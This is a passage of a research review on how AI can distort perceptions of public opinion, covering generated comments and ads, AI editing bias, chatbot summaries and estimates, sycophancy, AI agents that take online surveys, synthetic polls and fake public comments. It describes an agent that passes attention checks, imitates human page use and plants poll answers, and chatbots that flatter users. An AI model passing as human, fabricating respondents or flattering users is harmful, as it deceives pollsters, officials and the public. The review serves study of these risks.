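Campaigns can also fake public opinion with video. Television news often shows short street interviews with ordinary people, known as vox pops. Ross, Chadwick and Vaccari (2021) review experiments in which such interviews gave viewers a sense of public consensus even when the people in them were unrepresentative. With AI video, a campaign can invent a nurse, a farmer and a pensioner who all oppose the same tax, instead of finding real people who will say so on camera. The experiments used real interviews. It seems fair to expect invented ones to work as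 well on viewers who don't notice that the people are fake, but less so if viewers come to distrust street interviews in general.

Political campaigns already have generative AI tools and use them to make ads. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) gives a count for the 2026 US midterm elections more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind about 90 percent of the ads. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70 percent had no AI disclosure.

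These numbers measure volume and don't show that the ads changed a vote or anyone's idea of what other voters think. They include ads that used AI only in place of stock footage, as well as one that attributed a fabricated monologue to a Texas Senate candidate. Neither use presents invented people as real citizens. Only ads that do so belong with generated participants, and the totals don't show how many there were.

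### The case for doubt

Sceptics can point to the best-known influence campaign of the past decade, in which Russia's state-backed Internet Research Agency ran a large network of fake accounts on Twitter in 2016. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the network's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Zhongren Chen and colleagues tested political persuasion by chatbots and concluded that the difficulty of getting voters to engage with them substantially limits their influence outside experiments, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* Warnings that AI fakes could swing the 2024 elections also look too strong in hindsight. Schroeder and colleagues list deepfakes in four countries' campaigns that year but do not claim that they changed any result.

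People may also be hard to influence by simple means. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave awards to Reddit users from either an account that looked human or one that called itself a bot, in a study of 2,442 posts and comments. The awards did not make people more active. Users seemed to become less active when a bot said it had given the award by lottery, but this evidence is weak because the researchers didn't correct for making many comparisons. Oda and colleagues caution that people may be less resistant to accounts that simulate human conversation.

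People who take the threat seriously can reply that 2016 is a poor guide to what AI makes possible. The Russian campaign relied on human labour, which limited how many accounts it could run and how quickly it could adapt. Schroeder and colleagues also note that it aimed to spread distrust as well as to change opinions. The objection about chatbots applies less to comments, because people have to choose to talk to a chatbot but come across comments while reading something else.

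Bots can also spread falsehoods when they contact few people directly, according to a model in *The strength of weak bots* by Keijzer and Mäs. The reason for such results, as Oda and colleagues explain it, is that a bot that pushes gently does not alienate its followers or people connected to them, so its message can travel further through real people. This is again a simulation, but it shows that counting only direct contacts can miss part of a bot's effect.

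A campaign can mislead people about public opinion without changing their own opinions. Someone who reads a hundred generated comments in favour of a war may still oppose it but conclude that most people support it. Evidence about people's own opinions and turnout in 2016 can't rule this out.

On national elections, the sceptics still have the better evidence. Exposure in 2016 was very uneven. If 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, the average user in that group saw about 230 times as much as the average user outside it, yet any effect was too small for researchers to detect. In small forums, however, a few dozen comments can make up half of what people read, and the experiments with forged comments suggest that readers would be misled.

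### Mistaking people for bots

People can also make the opposite error and dismiss real opinions as fake. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants had an AI account in their social network. Afterwards, 51 percent of them said they had interacted with a bot, compared with 22 percent of the control group, whose networks apparently contained none.

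At those rates, most suspicions would be wrong wherever bots are uncommon. Suppose one discussion in ten contains a bot, and 1,000 people each take part in a different discussion. Of the 100 who meet a bot, 51 say so. Of the 900 who don't, 198 say they did. About four in five of the people who report a bot are then mistaken. Suspicion didn't protect those who were right, either. The AI account was widely recognised but still influenced participants, moving them toward the truth in that experiment.

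Detection software can wrong people in the same way. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran 59,947 Reddit posts through an older OpenAI detector, which flagged 1.9 percent of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of posts by other users. The difference is small, and AI may have written some of the flagged posts, but even a low rate of false alarms matters when people write most of the text. If AI writes 1.9 percent of replies, and a tool flags all of them along with 1.7 percent of human replies, people wrote nearly half of the flagged replies.

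People mistaken for bots probably lose influence. Chen and colleagues found that participants at first resisted adopting expressions from partners they perceived as AI. In one of their conditional claims, Schroeder and colleagues expect that people will falsely accuse opponents of being bots to discredit them, and that some operators may even welcome having their fake accounts exposed, because it spreads doubt about everyone else's. The "dead internet theory", the idea that bots produce much of what happens online, is already a popular form of this suspicion, though Yu and colleagues call it speculative.

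The studies of false suspicion measured whether people thought they had met a bot or whether software flagged a post, so they don't show how far suspicion distorts guesses about public opinion. The distortion would depend on whom people suspect. In the original forum of 1,000 real people and no bots, a reader who dismissed half of all comments as fake, whatever they said, would still see 30 percent support for view A. A supporter of A who dismissed half of the comments against A and none of those for it would count 300 for and 350 against, and would estimate support at 46 percent.

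## AI that rewrites, summarises or reports what people think

AI can also distort how people see public opinion when everyone posting is real. Suppose 100 residents post about a new cycle lane, and many of them click a button to have AI improve their wording. "It might help a bit" becomes "This is exactly what our street needs." Anyone who reads the thread will think support is stronger than it is. An AI summary of the thread could also mislead people, as could a chatbot asked what residents think of the lane.

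### Editing people's posts

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine LLMs draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original human-written texts. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts of known stance. The researchers left out edits that switched sides, since a user would probably reject those.

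The edits still changed the scores. On a set of Twitter posts, Google's Gemma 3 made texts on atheism more negative and texts on the other five topics more positive. The other models mostly showed similar patterns. A model's editing bias correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly, but on atheism the two were opposite. Asking a chatbot for its opinion is therefore a poor test of how it will edit.

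Some of this bias may come from a generally enthusiastic tone rather than a political leaning, since the five topics on which Gemma 3 made posts more positive include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The scores did reflect political views, because edits on abortion became less favourable when the researchers gave the model a more conservative viewpoint, but no human readers judged the posts.

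Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, did use human readers. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. One of three chatbots then wrote another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

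On 100-point scales, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. It also made them seem more hopeful, less angry, better educated and more likely to be native English speakers. The distortions were about half as large when the chatbot worked from a full paragraph rather than only a rating or bullet points. Writers left 77 percent of the AI versions unchanged and preferred 63 percent of them to their own text, although most did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

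If AI makes supporters and opponents seem more extreme by the same amount, the average opinion looks the same but the public looks more divided. People already tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and this could make that worse. But Röttger and colleagues did not measure a perception gap, because they asked readers about individual writers, not about how many people shared each view.

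The distortion was also hard to remove. Warning writers about it did not make them edit more. Telling the chatbot to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several drafts and using software trained on readers' ratings to pick the most faithful one reduced it to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, so companies may have little reason to do this.

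### How a small bias could grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what might happen if AI edited posts across a whole social network. In their model, people repeatedly average the opinion they started with and the opinions they see:

x_i(t + 1) = λ_i × x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) × Σ_j W_ij × y_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x_i(0) is the opinion they started with. Their stubbornness, λ_i (lambda), is the weight they give to that starting opinion. W_ij is the influence of person j on person i, and the influences on each person add up to 1. y_j(t) is the opinion others see in j's post after AI has edited it. Without AI, it would equal x_j(t).

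In the simplest version, the AI pulls every opinion toward a fixed neutral point ν (nu):

y = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

The number m is the weight that the original opinion keeps. If m is 0.8, each edit moves the opinion a fifth of the way to the neutral point. The *one-off bias* is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once:

one-off bias = (1 − m) × (ν − average starting opinion)

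If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion eventually shifts by

shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.8, the neutral point is 0.8 and the average starting opinion is 0.40, which is slightly against. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. The amplification factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 1.59, so the average opinion shifts by about 0.13 in total. It rises to 0.46 after one step and 0.49 after two, then passes the midpoint and settles at 0.53. The bias grows because people move toward the edited posts and then write new posts that reflect their changed opinions, and the AI edits those posts too.

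The effect would be smaller if people were more stubborn. With λ at 0.6, the same one-off bias of 0.08 would produce a shift of only 0.05. The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example means λ must be below 0.44.

The model also shows why a small misperception can hide a large effect. At the start of the example, the average opinion is 0.40, but the edited posts suggest it is 0.48. At the end, the average is 0.53 and the posts suggest 0.58. A survey at the end would find that people misjudged each other less than at the start, but only because their own opinions had moved toward what the edited posts suggested.

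Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits modelled on Gemma 3's. When only 60 percent of users had AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The simple formula gives a factor that large only if λ is about 0.1 or lower, meaning that people give others' posts at least nine times as much weight as their own starting opinion.

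The model assumes that people take edited posts at face value and move toward them by a fixed amount, so its results don't measure how people respond. Experiments with people have supported the original model without AI, but Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test their version on a real platform. The simple formula also assumes that editing brings opinions closer together, while readers in the British study thought editing made opinions more extreme. In 2026, LinkedIn withdrew its button for improving posts, which was one of the researchers' main examples.

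### Explaining and summarising posts

X's "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to add context to posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions for the feature five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Each run produced three one-sentence claims, and another LLM sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance.

When a post was pro-choice, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10 percent opposed it, compared with more than half and 4 percent when a post was pro-life. After allowing for repeated runs on the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support the post's side when the post was pro-life, with a 95 percent interval of 9 to 38 points.

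They traced this to one of X's four guidelines, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the difference was no longer statistically significant. X's instructions cover posts on any subject, so the company may not have intended a slant on abortion. The posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, so Grok may behave differently on other posts. It is also unclear how such context affects how common people think a view is, since a supporting fact can make a view seem better founded but no more common.

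Summaries can affect perceived opinion more directly, because many people will read only the summary of a discussion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion was in the minority. Every model tested represented these self-described minority opinions less well than the others in its summaries.

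Any short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out, and leaving out rare views is often reasonable. But a reader can't tell whether a missing view is held by 2 percent of people or 20 percent. People usually overestimate small shares, but summaries that omit rare views could lower their guesses.

### Asking a chatbot what the public thinks

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses answers that LLMs gave almost daily during the 2024 US election campaign. The LLMs were asked what percentage of voters would rate each candidate favourably in exit polls. All nine model versions that gave usable answers for Kamala Harris overestimated her favourability compared with five real polls. The median was about 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two versions of GPT-4 gave more than 80 percent. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both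 directions. Internet access did not consistently make the answers more accurate.

These models are old, and a forecast of an exit poll can reasonably differ from a poll taken months earlier, but that hardly explains a figure above 80 percent. The errors were also all in the same direction, so people who compared answers from several chatbots would have become more confident without getting much closer to the truth.

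A chatbot might also estimate what people believe about each other. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested this with the 125-country climate survey described earlier. They asked four LLMs to estimate each country's average guess about how many people would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. The table shows the average error when the models had only the country's name and when they also had the percentage of people who were actually willing. The last column shows each model's estimate of how far people underestimated others' willingness, on average, when the model also had economic and other data. The actual average underestimate, counting each country equally, was 29 percentage points.

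| Model | Error with country name only (points) | Error with actual willingness added (points) | Estimated average underestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini did worse with the extra information because they relied on it too heavily, as if people had a good idea of how willing others were. The two better models were about as accurate as a simple regression, which explained 59 percent of the variation between countries. That figure implies that guessing the true worldwide average for every country would produce an error of only about 7 points. With only the country's name, the LLMs therefore seem to have done no better than someone guessing that average every time. All four were less accurate for poorer countries and those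 where fewer people use the internet.

Powdthavee and Geiger also tested the models on 24 perception gaps about American climate policies. Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's 17. Some of this accuracy may come from memorised results, since at least one of the surveys appeared in 2022, before the models' training ended. The study doesn't show that LLMs can estimate how many people support a policy, because its most accurate estimates started from the actual level of support.

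### Groups that look too uniform

LLMs also tend to make the members of a group look too alike. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models answering as members of a social group gave much less varied opinions than real people did, and overestimated how common the group's main opinion was. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes a similar loss of variety to the extra training that companies use to align models.

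It is less clear whether LLMs exaggerate the differences between groups. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), the median model produced differences between groups that were only about a fifth as large as the real ones. For example, Black Americans were 20 percentage points less likely than white Americans to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the opposite. Political views explained about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

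A loss of variety within groups could explain part of this disagreement. Suppose the variation in an attitude has ten equal parts, one between political groups and nine within them. If a model keeps the differences between groups but shrinks the variation within them from nine parts to half a part, politics explains 1 / 1.5, or 67 percent, of the remaining variation, up from 10 percent. The groups' averages are no further apart, but politics now seems to predict people's views much better. This can't explain why the differences between groups shrank in the other study, which used different questions and models.

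Most of these results come from models playing survey respondents, so a chatbot that describes a group may do better. If it does not, someone who asks what Republicans think could get an answer that leaves out most of the disagreement among them.

### Simulated groups that hide their views

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) tested whether simulated groups of LLMs can reproduce pluralistic ignorance. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 AI agents discussed a policy, such as a ban on petrol leaf blowers. The instructions gave 16 agents private reasons to oppose the policy and four agents reasons to support it.

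Depending on the model, 64 to 94 percent of the agents who privately opposed the policy made neutral or supportive statements in public. When one participant then objected openly, opposition rose by more than 30 points in 48 percent of scenarios for GPT-4o, and in no more than 26 percent for each of the other seven models. Eighty percent of the group privately opposed the policy, but after the discussion, agents from three models estimated the share at 66, 49 and 42 percent on average.

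The opponents' instructions described other people as supportive and told the agents to fit in. With both parts removed, 52 to 92 percent still conformed, which YS takes as evidence that conformity emerges from the discussion itself. But the agents apparently still read a description of who had endorsed the policy, which was written to make dissent seem socially risky.

The simulation shows how LLMs act when their instructions give them an opinion and a reason to hide it, not how often people hide their opinions or how many would speak up after one person objected. YS suggests that simulated groups are more stable than human ones, but only a matching experiment on people could show whether that is true in these scenarios, and by how much.

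### Chatbots that agree with the user

Chatbots often flatter users and take their side, which researchers call *sycophancy*. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), this can make users overconfident because the chatbot picks examples that fit what they already believe. A user who treats each example as independent evidence becomes more certain without learning anything. Sycophancy could strengthen false consensus in the same way if people took a chatbot's agreement as a sign of what others think.

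Most experiments have not measured how AI affects people's estimates of what others think. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic became more convinced that they had been right than those whose chatbot was less agreeable, but someone can feel sure they were right and still think that most people would disagree.

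Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured what people believed about others' choices. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Afterwards they guessed how many other participants had chosen each way, with a small reward for accuracy.

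Without a chatbot, the guesses showed the usual false consensus, and those of people leaning in opposite directions differed by about 0.55 standard deviations. An ordinary chatbot reduced this difference by 0.11 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though 62 percent of the arguments it raised favoured the user's side. A chatbot told to be more supportive, which favoured the user's side in 77 percent of its arguments, left the difference unchanged but made people more confident in their original leaning.

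The reduction was smaller (0.07) and less certain before the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants. Most of the decisions were economic, and the only policy question was about a hypothetical trade-off between income and inflation. Months of talking about immigration with an agreeable chatbot could have a different effect. But this experiment does not support the fear that a sycophantic chatbot raises people's estimates of how common their own views are.

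### Passing on real survey results

A chatbot could also narrow perception gaps by reporting the results of good surveys. Even a fairly imprecise answer could help where people are far off. The average American underestimated support for a carbon tax by 30 points, so a chatbot estimate that was 15 points too low would still halve the error. But the same 15-point error would leave people worse informed on questions they already judge well.

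An accurate answer would come from a recent survey, with its date and wording, rather than from the model's own estimate of public opinion. Powdthavee and Geiger suggest using LLMs to estimate where perception gaps are likely to be large, so that researchers can survey those places first. The estimates would not need to be as accurate for this purpose, since a survey would then check them. But the models are least reliable in poorer and less connected countries, so a small estimated gap there would be a weak reason not to run a survey.

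## Polls and public comments when respondents can be generated

A survey can correct the impressions people get from feeds, friends and chatbots because the pollster decides whom to ask. On a social platform, a group's prominence depends on how often its members post and how widely the software shows their posts. In a random sample, someone who never posts is as likely to be chosen as someone who posts all day. People who know how such sampling works draw stronger conclusions from a representative poll than from a convenience sample, according to Oktar and Lombrozo in *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs*. Polls already have weaknesses, such as careless respondents and loose wording, and with AI, even a careful, coherent answer may not come from a real person.

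### An AI that takes surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that fills in online surveys by itself. One part reads the survey page, including pictures and video. The other passes each question to an LLM, in most tests OpenAI's o4-mini, along with an invented persona and the answers so far, which keeps the answers consistent. For example, an 88-year-old persona with three children reported spending no time at children's sports because the children had grown up. The program can also imitate reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. Its instructions are about 500 words long and don't explain how to answer any particular question.

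Westwood gave the program 20 attention checks under each of 300 personas, and it failed 10 of the 6,000. When told to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an LLM, it always typed 17. It also declined nearly all tasks that are easy for an LLM but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code, but it correctly named suspiciously many state capitals. Completing a survey that paid $1.50 cost about five cents.

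An extra instruction to favour the Republicans raised the share of personas who would vote Republican for president in 2028 from 38.3 to 97.3 percent. The personas still reported about the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would not have noticed the manipulation. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 planted answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents.

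Planted answers shift a poll by the same arithmetic as planted comments. In a poll of 1,500 people with 48 percent for candidate A, 720 people support A. Adding 61 answers for A makes 781 out of 1,561, a bare majority. If the pollster stops at 1,500 answers, so that planted answers replace real ones, 58 are enough. The change is smaller than the poll's margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a careful reader would have considered the race too close to call in either case. However, averaging many polls reduces random errors but does not remove errors that someone has planted in the same direction.

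### Getting into a real panel

Most of those trials tested whether the answers looked human. To save time, Westwood generated the answers without running the part of the program that imitates a person using the page. An attacker would also need accounts on a survey panel, invitations to the right poll, and a way past any checks the company runs over months. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that nobody has shown an agent doing all this unnoticed. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, compares the difference between the trials and a real attack to the difference between robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault.

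The objection is fair, though two signatories of the reply have a stake in the matter. One works for the survey platform Prolific and the other used to advise it. The signatories also complain that Westwood withheld the code, which is only partly true. Westwood published the analysis code but withheld the scripts that submit answers.

Two studies from 2026 tried to count AI agents on survey platforms and got different results. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and in 1 percent or less everywhere else. Even the agents on MTurk looked more like scripted bots than LLMs. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online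 survey platforms*, found that 6 to 41 percent of respondents on seven platforms failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people they had verified in person. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the rates were about 6 percent on Prolific, 10 percent on CloudResearch and 40 percent on MTurk.

If those tests catch every agent, and real respondents fail them as often as the verified people did, then the share of agents a follows from the failure rate f:

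a = (f − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

This gives 3.7 percent for Prolific. The table shows how the result of a poll in which 48 percent of real respondents support A would change under each estimate.

| Platform and study | Agents (%) | A's share if all agents back A (%) | A's share if agents split evenly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms other than MTurk, Gordon and colleagues (upper limit) | 1 | 48.5 | 48.0 |
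| Prolific, Zhang and colleagues | 3.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| CloudResearch, Zhang and colleagues | 7.8 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| MTurk, Gordon and colleagues (upper figure) | 16 | 56.3 | 48.3 |
| MTurk, Zhang and colleagues | 38.5 | 68.0 | 48.8 |

Both sets of estimates have problems. People at home are probably more distracted than people in a room with a researcher, so more of them may fail a test without using AI. Prolific paid for the lower estimates and built the detection tool, which outsiders cannot examine, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The tool recognised all 125 surveys that AI completed in a trial, but the trial used common chatbots and Prolific's own agent, and a program designed to evade detection might be harder to catch.

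The last column is probably closer to what happens now. Someone who runs agents to collect survey fees has no reason to favour a candidate, so the agents would barely change poll results in a close race. They could, however, badly inflate estimates of rare views. Westwood shows that planting answers is feasible, but doesn't show that anyone has used AI to do it.

Most bad survey data still seems to come from people. When Litman's team showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk workers with a record of poor answers, 96 percent used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant, which suggests they were people in India, not bots. But that research ended in 2023, before agents were this capable. In the November 2024 Pew Research Center survey, Mercer judged 12 percent of the written answers problematic and only 1 percent probable AI text, though subtler AI answers may have been missed.

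Real respondents can also ask a chatbot what to answer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the 712,930 submissions they had made to more than 127,000 studies. Sixty-eight percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they had used it for only 1 percent of submissions, and that rate did not rise in more than three years. Many people use it occasionally, which helps explain much higher figures elsewhere, such as the 34 percent of Prolific respondents in a survey Westwood cites who said they had used AI for written answers.

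In just over half of the affected submissions, the chatbot supplied a personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference. That is about one submission in 180 overall, too few to distort most polls. The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers did not have. Sehgal and colleagues also found that workers were paid in all 60 cases that had a payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

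### Which polls are exposed

The risk depends mainly on whether people can sign themselves up. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit whoever happens to be browsing are most at risk, and polls that draw random phone numbers or addresses are probably immune. Pew Research Center picks home addresses at random and invites people by post. In Pew's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy calculates that someone with five fake accounts on open panels, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month, while a member of Pew's panel who let AI do the work would make about $22. Fraudsters with political motives don't care about the money, but they still can't choose to be in a random sample. Interviews in people's homes would be even harder to fake from a distance.

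These methods are slow and expensive, and few people who are contacted respond. The cumulative response rate for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) was 3 percent, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pollsters weight the answers to adjust for this, but weighting can go wrong. A random sample therefore protects against generated answers but doesn't guarantee an accurate result.

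### Leaving people out on purpose

Some companies now poll LLMs deliberately, a practice called *silicon sampling*. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and asks how this person would answer. The researcher then repeats this for hundreds of descriptions. The method is meant to give quick, cheap results, even for groups that are hard to reach.

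A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research sees some good uses for simulated respondents, such as testing a questionnaire on them to find faulty questions before real people see it. But Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, rate simulating answers as the riskiest of the core uses of AI they consider, especially when the simulated answers replace people entirely. They describe the evidence as mixed. An early study found that simulated answers resembled human ones in detail, but others found too little variation or, in a simulated German election, a bias toward the Greens and the Left. Simulations based on long interviews with real people did better than those based on a few demographic facts, but someone has to conduct the interviews first.

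The pollster G. Elliott Morris and the survey firm Verasight compared several models with a real poll. The models' estimates of Donald Trump's approval rating and of voting intentions for Congress were off by 4 to 23 points (FlowingData, *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling*, 2025). Errors were larger for some groups, and the models almost never produced a "don't know" response. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a reason to publicise such failures, but the academic studies found broadly similar problems.

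Even if better models reduce these errors, simulated polls may still be a poor check on false impressions. Models can learn from thousands of published polls about Trump but do much worse on new questions, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. They are therefore most accurate where people could look up a real poll. On a new issue, a model has to rely on what people have written about it, which overrepresents those who write the most.

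Mixing simulated and real people also makes a poll look more precise than it is. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* reports that in March 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" a sample of 373 people with 114 AI agents. If 48 percent of the people and 60 percent of the agents in such a poll favoured a proposal, the published figure would be 51 percent. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 4.4 points for all 487 respondents, but the margin for the 373 real people is 5.1 points.

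Readers may not find out that a poll's respondents were simulated. The same month, the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trusted their own doctors and nurses. Axios disclosed only in a later correction that the finding came from a simulation by the company Aaru, according to Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*. A majority may well trust them, but the simulation did not ask anyone. The task force wants pollsters to state how many humans took part. The aggregator FiftyPlusOne refuses to include simulated polls and gives its reasons in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

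A dishonest pollster can make up results without surveying or simulating anyone. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating data, in what it called an "experimental project" to expose the industry's weaknesses. Major aggregators, including the New York Times, had used its numbers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that AI services had also repeated them in answers about 15 midterm races. Inventing a whole poll took less effort than infiltrating a genuine one, and FiftyPlusOne caught the fabrication only by examining the raw data.

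### Comments and letters to government

Officials also judge opinion by the comments people choose to send them, without drawing a sample. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments after inviting the public to respond to its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's 2021 report *Fake Comments* found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many using real people's names without consent. Another 9.3 million supported the existing rules, and a single college student had submitted most of those with simple software. The fake comments were split almost evenly between the two sides, and they outnumbered the remaining comments by more than four to one.

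None of this required an LLM, and the repeated wording helped investigators. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested comments without that clue in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). Weiss used GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal website. They made up 55 percent of all comments received. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss later told the agency and withdrew the generated comments.

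In 2025 the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area rejected rules to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that when agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the messages. Others may have agreed to send a letter worded by AI, in which case the opinions were real. It is unclear whether the comments decided the vote. US agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them, which should limit the effect of volume.

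Legislators have more reason to count the messages they receive. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators in 2020. Each email was written by either students or the LLM GPT-3 and argued for one side of an issue such as gun control or policing. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the students' emails. The difference should have been much larger if their offices had recognised many of the emails as machine-written. However, a reply doesn't show that anyone changed their idea of what constituents want, and some offices may answer nearly everything.

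### What politicians think voters want

Politicians misjudged their constituents' opinions long before AI could generate messages to them. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state legislators and candidates how many of their constituents held various views. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative positions on the nine issues studied, and Republicans overestimated it the most.

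Part of this could be hedging, since a guess that drifts toward 50 percent looks like a conservative bias where most constituents take the liberal side. But hedging doesn't explain why Republicans and Democrats gave different guesses about the same district. False consensus could explain that, and so could differences in who contacts legislators. Broockman and Skovron found that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, particularly Republican ones.

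The same pattern appears outside the United States. For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?* (2024), Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and most overestimated how conservative voters are. In *The People Think What I Think* (2024), Furnas and LaPira found that American lobbyists, civil servants and journalists were similarly inaccurate, but their errors followed their own opinions instead of leaning to one side.

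If letters do shape these beliefs, local politicians would be the easiest to mislead. If an office received 12 letters in favour of a bill and 28 against, 16 generated letters in favour would make opinion look evenly split. Few state legislative districts have their own polls that would show otherwise.

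## Telling people the true figures

Legislators who misjudge their districts, and citizens who misjudge each other, could learn the truth from a good poll. But publishing a figure changes what people do only if they believe it, go on believing it, and care what others think when they make the decision in question. The effect is roughly a product:

effect = G × a × r × b

Here G is the true figure minus people's guess, in points. The fraction of that gap they close when they hear the true figure is a, and r is the fraction of that movement that remains when researchers measure the outcome. Finally, b is the change in the outcome for each point of change in belief.

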